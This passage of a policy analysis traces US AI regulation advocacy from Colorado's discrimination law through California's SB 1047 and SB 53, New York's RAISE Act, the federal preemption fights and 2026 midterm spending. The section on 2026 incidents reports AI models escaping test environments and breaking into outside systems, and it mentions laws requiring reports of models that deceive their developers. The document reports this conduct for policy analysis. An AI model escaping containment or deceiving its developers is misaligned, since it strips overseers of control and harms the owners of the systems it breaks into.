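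Existing discrimination law may turn out to matter more. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday in 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to pursue age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. Mobley still had to prove his case, but he could sue without a new AI law or an agency taking up his case.

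### How Colorado's law changed

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but only the attorney general could enforce it. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking legislators to change it, and in 2025 they moved its start date from February to June 2026.

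The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14 (FastDemocracy, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The lawsuit may have added urgency, but the old law would probably have changed anyway. According to the Colorado House Democrats, a task force that Polis had convened had already spent six months on a new framework.

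*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the state's shift from preventing discrimination to giving people notice. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a low score from screening software. Under the 2024 law, the landlord and the software company would have had to take reasonable care that the score didn't discriminate, even if nobody complained. Under the new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the landlord must explain what part the software played. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the tenant can ask to correct a false eviction record but not the score itself.

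The replacement still covers more than some other rules. It applies to software that helps "make, guide or assist" a decision if the output has more than a trivial effect, and it does not exempt small companies or non-profits. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment. Where those rules apply, though, they generally require companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

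Business groups and advocates are now fighting over the details of Colorado's law. The attorney general's office has said it will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) quotes this phrase for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, but wants something firmer, such as a twelve-month delay after the final rules come out. EPIC testified at the October hearing and filed comments with two other advocacy groups, warning that companies could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. Yackee and Yackee found that only business comments influenced federal rules, which is a reason to expect industry to gain more from this stage, although advocates did take part here.

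### California's Automated Decisions Safety Act

California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried for years to pass a similar law. Her 2025 bill, AB 1018, would have required developers to test systems for bias and given people notice of important automated decisions and a way to appeal them. A service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), and it passed the Assembly 50 to 16. EPIC belonged to a coalition of 48 organizations that supported the bill (EPIC, 2025).

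More than 70 organizations opposed the bill (CalMatters, 2025), including technology companies, venture capital firms and Kaiser Permanente, the state's largest health care provider. The body that sets policy for California's courts also objected, estimating the cost at up to $300 million a year and warning that judges might lose the risk scores they use before trial. A TechEquity official had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill. Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026, partly because of the industry's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

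She then gave up much of the bill. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, the August 28, 2026 version no longer required impact assessments and let companies give the initial notice on their websites. Several of its definitions match those in Colorado's new law almost word for word, so California's compromise seems to have been modeled on Colorado's. Even this version failed to pass the Senate before the session ended, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes.

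A narrower bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, did better. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, a year after vetoing an earlier version. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

Unions told Governor Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run, and he signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Few other advocates can make such a threat. Unions have members, money and endorsements to offer, so they are among the large groups that Olson expected to organize successfully. AB 1018 had a powerful union behind it too, but it also covered hospitals, banks, insurers, landlords and courts,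 each of which had a reason to fight it. The No Robo Bosses Act covered only the relationship between employers and workers, which probably made it easier to pass.

The employment law could still have the same weakness as New York's. An employer can avoid the ban on relying solely on software by having a manager approve each recommendation. The requirement to corroborate the result should make this harder, but a regulator would need to see how managers work to know whether they check the recommendations before approving them.

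### Why some wins held

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit police settlement | Williams's lawyers, in court | Little without access to police records |
| AI Act prohibitions | National authorities | Products on sale, but rarely police use |
| New York City hiring law | A city agency | Posted audits, but not who needs one |
| Colorado's 2024 law | The attorney general (never took effect) | Very little |

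A named regulator helps only if it looks for violations. New York's agency waited for complaints from people who had no way of knowing what had happened to them. Raji similarly questioned whether California's agencies would have the resources to enforce AB 1018.

A right to sue does more to keep a rule enforced when an agency is passive, as the Illinois biometric law showed. But only one of the AI and privacy bills California enacted in 2026, the one on children's chatbots, created a new right for injured people to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

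Legal duties work better when outsiders can tell whether someone has met them. Anyone with the photographs could repeat the *Gender Shades* test, and the companies knew it. New York could fix much of its enforcement problem by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software. A missing statement would be a clear violation, and a false one could expose the employer to a fraud claim.

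Advocates also need money after the law passes. EPIC worked on Colorado's rules five months after the governor signed the bill, when the work could attract little publicity. A funder who pays only for campaigns to pass laws would miss this stage, leaving the rule-making largely to company lawyers.

It is hard to tell how much each feature contributes, because there are only a handful of cases and strong rules attract stronger attacks. Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination drew a federal lawsuit and two years of lobbying. New York's law has stayed on the books since 2021, possibly because it costs most employers so little that they have no reason to fight it.

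## AI safety campaigns from open letters to state law

AI safety groups began by asking for much more than audits or notices. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he set up his AI company, xAI.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

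Neither open letter produced a rule, though together they made human extinction a more respectable subject in politics. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then California legislators had used the same threshold, and safety groups had shifted to demands that a legislature could vote on.

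### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. He had been attending evening discussions about AI with local researchers and activists. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and conducted anonymous interviews with people in the campaign, an acquaintance of the author had explained AI risk to Wiener a few months earlier. Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise, and Encode Justice, founded by teenagers, recruited young supporters. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, which the bill included.

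The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut them down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a catastrophe, and the attorney general could have sued them if they failed. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) reported on the bill after it passed the legislature.

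Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Anthropic came to support it after Wiener accepted some of the company's suggestions. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, opposed it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition. After opponents released a poll with loaded wording, supporters worked with a critic on a neutral version, in which Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

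California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models would give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone held this view and attributes the veto to wealthy investors close to Newsom, especially Ron Conway, who had helped him defeat a recall election. This explanation may well be right, but it comes from the losing side, and the blog offers no direct evidence of what Conway said to Newsom. The governor's argument also has some merit, because a threshold based on computing power can miss a capable model now that training is more efficient.

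The advocates had a popular bill and large majorities in both chambers, but they lacked the support of the governor, whose signature they needed. Baumgartner's team found much the same pattern in the 98 lobbying issues it studied, where support from rank-and-file legislators helped advocates less than support from senior officials.

### The governor's experts and SB 53

Newsom softened the veto by asking a group of experts to recommend something better. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent checks on companies' claims. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says these recommendations mostly matched what Newsom had vetoed, but that the report didn't seriously discuss legal liability.

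Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, and in July he rebuilt it around the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). This made a veto awkward for Newsom, since he would be rejecting his own experts' advice. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, had suggested after its veto that safety advocates split the bill into smaller pieces such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 roughly followed his suggestion.

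Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. Companies that had publicly attacked SB 1047 made most of their complaints about SB 53 privately in Wiener's office, according to Transformer. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text contains a narrower provision that allows California's emergency services office to recognize a federal rule that meets certain conditions.

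The legislature weakened the bill in late August and again on September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which the committee says were meant to address opponents' concerns:

- Independent audits, due to begin in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The main duties now applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
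- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only internally. They send confidential summaries to the state.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked for which change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. Dür's warning about lobbying in private applies here, but all the changes favored companies, so the companies' side probably asked for most of them.

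The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto. A single fine can be at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Large developers already published many of the required documents, but they did so voluntarily and inconsistently. A company that publishes a safety plan in California must now also follow it.

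The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, tried to use that duty against OpenAI in February 2026. It accused the company of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan called for, which would violate the law as well as break a promise. OpenAI denied the accusation.

### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's SB 53 was still in progress. The New York bill was stronger. It barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and repeat offenders faced fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, whose compromise had in effect limited what New York could get. The amendments removed the ban on risky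 releases and cut the top fine to $3 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticized it.

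| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General duty to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
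| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Advocates gave up most of what would have cost companies money. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first serious violation would have risen with the cost of training the model, up to $10 million for a $100 million model. The later laws set fixed fines that companies of this size would hardly notice. Wiener's office stated in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 creates no liability for harm caused by AI systems. Transformer suggests that published safety plans might still help people who sue, because a jury could use them to judge what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

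The three state laws share definitions, including a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. The advocates had therefore accepted weaker rules in exchange for wider coverage, and audits later made the rules somewhat stronger.

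It is too early to judge enforcement. California has been collecting incident reports since January 2026, but they are confidential. Its emergency services office must send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary every year starting on January 1, 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

### The 99–1 vote

None of these laws would have survived the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans put into a budget bill in May 2025. The bill was about a thousand pages long and passed the House by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had.

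Opposition to the ban grew quickly once people noticed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors. Child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, argued that the ban would wipe out laws protecting children online, and musicians feared losing a Tennessee law against copying their voices. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were a small part of the coalition.

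Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, on a five-year version meant to spare some of those laws. A day later she withdrew her support, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. The ban no longer had enough votes to pass, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Cruz also voted to remove it.

The margin therefore makes the fight look more lopsided than it was. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the five-year ban might have passed narrowly, and her main stated reasons for abandoning it concerned children and musicians. The ban would probably have failed even without the AI safety groups, but probably not without the governors, attorneys general and child safety groups. The AI safety groups still gained as much as anyone from its defeat, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act were only months from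 becoming law.

The White House tried again that autumn to ban state AI laws, through the annual defense bill. The Future of Life Institute alerted its 65,000 newsletter subscribers in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), and much of the same coalition returned to oppose the ban. Congress left it out of the bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

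An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after this one was issued. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child safety laws in place. That exception suggests the White House feared the child safety advocates in the coalition.

### What a federal law would cost advocates

By 2026, getting a federal safety law meant accepting preemption of state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

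The draft would also have overridden laws that mattered to other advocates. Trahan's office explained in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated images and sound. Campaigners on copyright and deepfakes cared about those laws much more than safety groups did. A federal deal could easily satisfy one kind of advocate while overriding laws that another kind supports.

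The FRONTIER Act, negotiated over seven weeks, would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's preemption of state law. Public Knowledge, a technology policy consumer group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

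Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the new system of private auditors would take years to build. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, Illinois might lose its audit requirement before the first audit in 2028, and large developers might face no audits for a time. A permanent ban on stricter state rules would also end the process that had brought audits back after California dropped them.

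The proposals became tougher in the autumn. A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several rival plans from early October. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a bill with an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut models down. Trahan published a separate bill on liability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence.

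None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Trahan was then revising the FRONTIER Act to give evaluators access inside the largest laboratories and let the government pause models whose developers fail to control catastrophic risk (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thinks a strong law with narrower preemption is much more likely because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump would still have to sign it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, insists there can be no compromise without serious preemption.

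California Governor Newsom's office published its next steps toward mandatory AI safety standards on November 18, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On December 7, legislators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is backing "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). The moratorium would write into law a narrower version of the pause that laboratories, most of them based in California, ignored when it was requested in 2023.

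### Briefings, marches and subpoenas

Safety groups disagree about whether to work quietly with politicians or put public pressure on companies. ControlAI, a London group, mostly works quietly with politicians. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one of its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The government had promised in 2024 to legislate on such systems but still hadn't. Few of the parliamentarians who backed ControlAI had any control over the government's timetable.

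PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes protests. About 60 people attended its June 2025 demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office, compared with about 500 at even the small march in the Belgian experiment on protests. PauseAI then got about 60 British lawmakers to sign a letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise, so the small crowd may have mattered less than gathering those signatures afterward.

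Encode combines the two approaches. It had about a thousand young volunteers by 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, but only about three full-time staff when it co-sponsored SB 53. Olson's theory explains why so few people paid for the campaign better than it explains how such a small staff got a bill through the legislature.

In August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI had a subpoena served at the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The company demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI was then defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk and subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticized it. OpenAI said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

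Subpoenas are ordinary in lawsuits, but one can seriously burden an organization with three employees. The head of the Midas Project, another recipient, said that insurers had become unwilling to cover his group. The subpoenas don't seem to have changed SB 53, which Newsom signed weeks later. When Calvin described the episode publicly in October, even an OpenAI executive said it didn't seem great. OpenAI gave a small opponent publicity it could not have afforded, as General Motors had done with Ralph Nader.

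Advocates also disagree about whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). The choice affects which laws a group can support. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53, but anyone who wants Anthropic to stop training new models would have trouble treating it as a partner.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

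Two days after the midterm elections, the Future of Life Institute published a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that groups backed by the AI industry had already accused safety groups of claiming credit for victories that weren't theirs. Both sides need to raise money, so the order of events is a better guide to what happened than their claims.

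AI safety became much more prominent in the summer of 2026. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's models had also escaped their test environments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" on August 4, and a September issue covered an Anthropic researcher whose resignation drew wide attention to the risk of extinction. In October David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also quit, writing that AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants.

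These events can't explain the state laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, before most people had heard of any escape. The releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 may have helped in Illinois, since they had made AI safety far more visible in Washington that spring (*AISN #73*).

In Congress, the incidents probably mattered more than the advocates did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) connects the new proposals from both parties to fears that developers were losing control of their models. Critics of the June draft found no general power in it to stop a dangerous model, but by September senators were discussing one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained that the FRONTIER Act left release decisions to developers,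 and Trahan's revision would partly fix this. But her revision followed the incidents and an election as well as the complaint, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

A skeptic can go further and argue that advocates predicted the response to the incidents but did little to cause it. Large developers already published most of what SB 53 requires, and Anthropic itself proposed in June that the industry slow down together. That month, the Trump administration, which had spent a year fighting state safety laws, temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable model without any new safety law from Congress. Almost anyone would also suggest audits, incident reports and an off switch after people lost control of a dangerous machine, because aviation and nuclear power have long had similar measures.

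This argument is weakest for California. Before SB 1047, no state agency or large constituency was asking for a law about AI catastrophes, and few voters ranked the subject among their top concerns. Newsom appointed his expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, which advocates helped write. Without that bill, there would probably have been no expert report, no SB 53 in its 2025 form, and no text for New York and Illinois to adapt. Some law might have followed the incidents, but it would have come at least a year later, and legislators would have had much less to build on.

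Sabatier's advice to prepare before the shock fits this history well. When the incidents came, legislators had definitions that had made it through three state legislatures, sponsors who knew the subject, and lists of what earlier bills had left out. Congress also had a reason to act, because otherwise the states would keep writing their own rules.

In September 2025, California legislators narrowed SB 53 so that a company has to report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody is hurt or killed. Companies must separately report some models that deceive their developers. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute objected that theft alone should be "a huge, huge red flag". Less than a year later, models broke into outside systems without any reported injuries, so companies may not have had to tell California about most of those cases. Trahan's revised bill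 would require companies to report near misses.

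## Predictions about AI advocates compared with what happened

Testing whether industry observers underestimate advocates requires predictions they made before they knew the results. The record of such predictions about AI is short, covering SB 1047, the attempts to ban state AI laws, and the 2026 midterms, the first general election in which AI companies and AI safety donors both spent heavily.

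### Bills in California and Congress

While SB 1047 was still pending in 2024, someone asked on an online forum, *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?* In 2022, the writer would have expected a bill opposed by the major laboratories to fail within its first three committees.

The writer offered five explanations. Industry might have less power over AI law than people thought, or more power in Washington than in California. Companies might have ignored the bill until late in the process. Wiener might be unusually good at building coalitions, or the bill might ask for so little that companies found it hard to attack. The writer also wondered whether companies still expected to win and were in no hurry, but that seemed odd because killing the bill quietly in committee would have hurt their image less than a public fight.

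Newsom's veto makes it more likely that the companies were in no hurry because they needed only the governor to stop the bill. The forum writer was wrong about the committees but right that the bill would fail. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, nine months after the veto, makes the idea that industry is stronger in Washington less plausible. But the writer was recalling what they would have predicted two years earlier, and people easily exaggerate such memories after a surprise.

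A November 2025 forecast about Congress did better. As the White House tried again to ban state AI laws, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described Republicans as openly split over the ban. Weeks later, Congress left the ban out of the defense bill.

Predictions that advocates would have little influence were also sometimes correct. In mid-2026, Hashim predicted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that a federal bill known as GAAIA would probably fail. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. Hashim, who regards AI regulation as urgent, added that AI safety advocates would not determine whether the bill passed. The bill had not become law by early December.

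### What people expected of Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest donors were the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which spends heavily against candidates who favor regulation and supports allies in both parties. Fairshake had claimed credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio in 2024.

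According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, political operatives in both parties privately named three major forces that every campaign in a competitive primary had to consider around the end of 2025: Leading the Future, the cryptocurrency industry and pro-Israel groups. The blog also included one operative's view that AI wasn't yet a big enough issue for voters.

Later accounts described stronger expectations. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, wrote that the industry had been "poised to act as a kingmaker". Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recalled that the network had looked as if it would "bulldoze" through the elections. Both articles appeared in October 2026, when the network was already in trouble, and a story about its decline is more dramatic if it once seemed very powerful. The operatives' milder comments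 are more reliable evidence of what people thought at the time.

Other observers had expected resistance. The day after the November 2025 state elections, Fortune (2025) called the politics of AI infrastructure an emerging issue. The winning candidates for governor in Virginia and New Jersey had both campaigned on making data centers help pay for the electricity grid. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, saw the same two victories as evidence of the power of "tech optimism", according to Pluribus News' *Big Tech friends, foes trumpet vastly different election takeaways* (2025). In March 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) suggested that local opposition to data centers might grow into a national movement.

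Leading the Future also misjudged some of its own donors. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an associate of the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. With less than three weeks left in the campaign, Hashim and Irwin predicted no big late moves. They were mostly right, since the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

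### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, became Leading the Future's main target. In *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim treated Bores's and Scott Wiener's campaigns for Congress as a test of whether technology money would crush candidates who ran on AI safety or whether those candidates would find valuable grassroots support. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently a record for a House candidate. But donors who worry about AI had learned from Carrick Flynn's failed congressional campaign in 2022 that money isn't enough to win.

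Wiener won his seat in November. Bores narrowly lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who got 39% of the vote. People had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Leading the Future had kept its promise to stop Bores, but it hardly mentioned the victory. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, and he also favors a moratorium on data centers. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Public First, the network attached to Public First Action, had backed Bores. Its co-leader, Brad Carson, called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich,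 who runs the Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin from a group that had not succeeded.

Kovacevich has a point, because Bores lost even though more than twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him. But Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians, and it seems to have had much less success with that. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, so if the attack on Bores was meant to make candidates avoid the subject, it failed with many of them.

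### The general election

According to Hashim, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by more than almost anyone had predicted. By the next morning, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Gage later put the House figure at more than 40.

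Estimates of what AI groups spent differ because the trackers include different committees and periods.

| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs, whole campaign | $79 million on 68 seats | Stan, from Tech Influence Watch |
| AI super PACs, to November 6 | $72.3 million ($27.9 million for industry, $44.4 million for its opponents) | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
| Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
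| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1 million | Stan |
| Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Stan |
| Public First, for Bores | About $12 million | Politico |
| All AI safety super PACs, for Bores | $19 million | Rogelberg |

Even Transformer's own figures don't match exactly. Hashim and Irwin reported in mid-October that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, slightly more than the industry total in the tracker three weeks later. The tracker probably leaves out some kinds of spending.

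After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act", which is hard to reconcile with the group's founding purpose.

The network spent up to $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which was its largest spending on a close general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage lists two more defeats in competitive races, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, whereas Hashim regards South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered. By either count, every Republican the network backed in a competitive race lost.

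Public First supported candidates in both parties who favored AI safeguards. The races Gage names, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats, allow a simple comparison between the networks.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network paid for the advertisements. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

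Three defeats are also a small sample. If each of Leading the Future's three Republicans had a one-in-three chance of winning and their results were independent, all three would lose about 30% of the time. That would happen more often in a year when a national swing hurt all of them.

Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attack candidates close to the AI industry. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and the Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat.

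Win rates can also mislead because they include races that the backed candidate was already expected to win. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024 had made Fairshake look powerful, and Leading the Future's founders copied its methods. In 2026, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won, which suggests that Fairshake may have claimed too much credit for his earlier defeat.

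### Data centers on the ballot

Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, according to Ballotpedia, an election reference site whose count Mills (2026) uses in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Lundry (2026) built a separate tracker and counted 46 of 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*. Lundry treats four rezoning votes in Wilmington, Ohio, as four measures, so some of the difference may come from how each tracker groups votes into measures.

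In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won a median of about 77% of the vote. It did better when the question was concrete, averaging 76% on measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on those that didn't. Its only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, on a measure that would have required an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects but made no mention of data centers.

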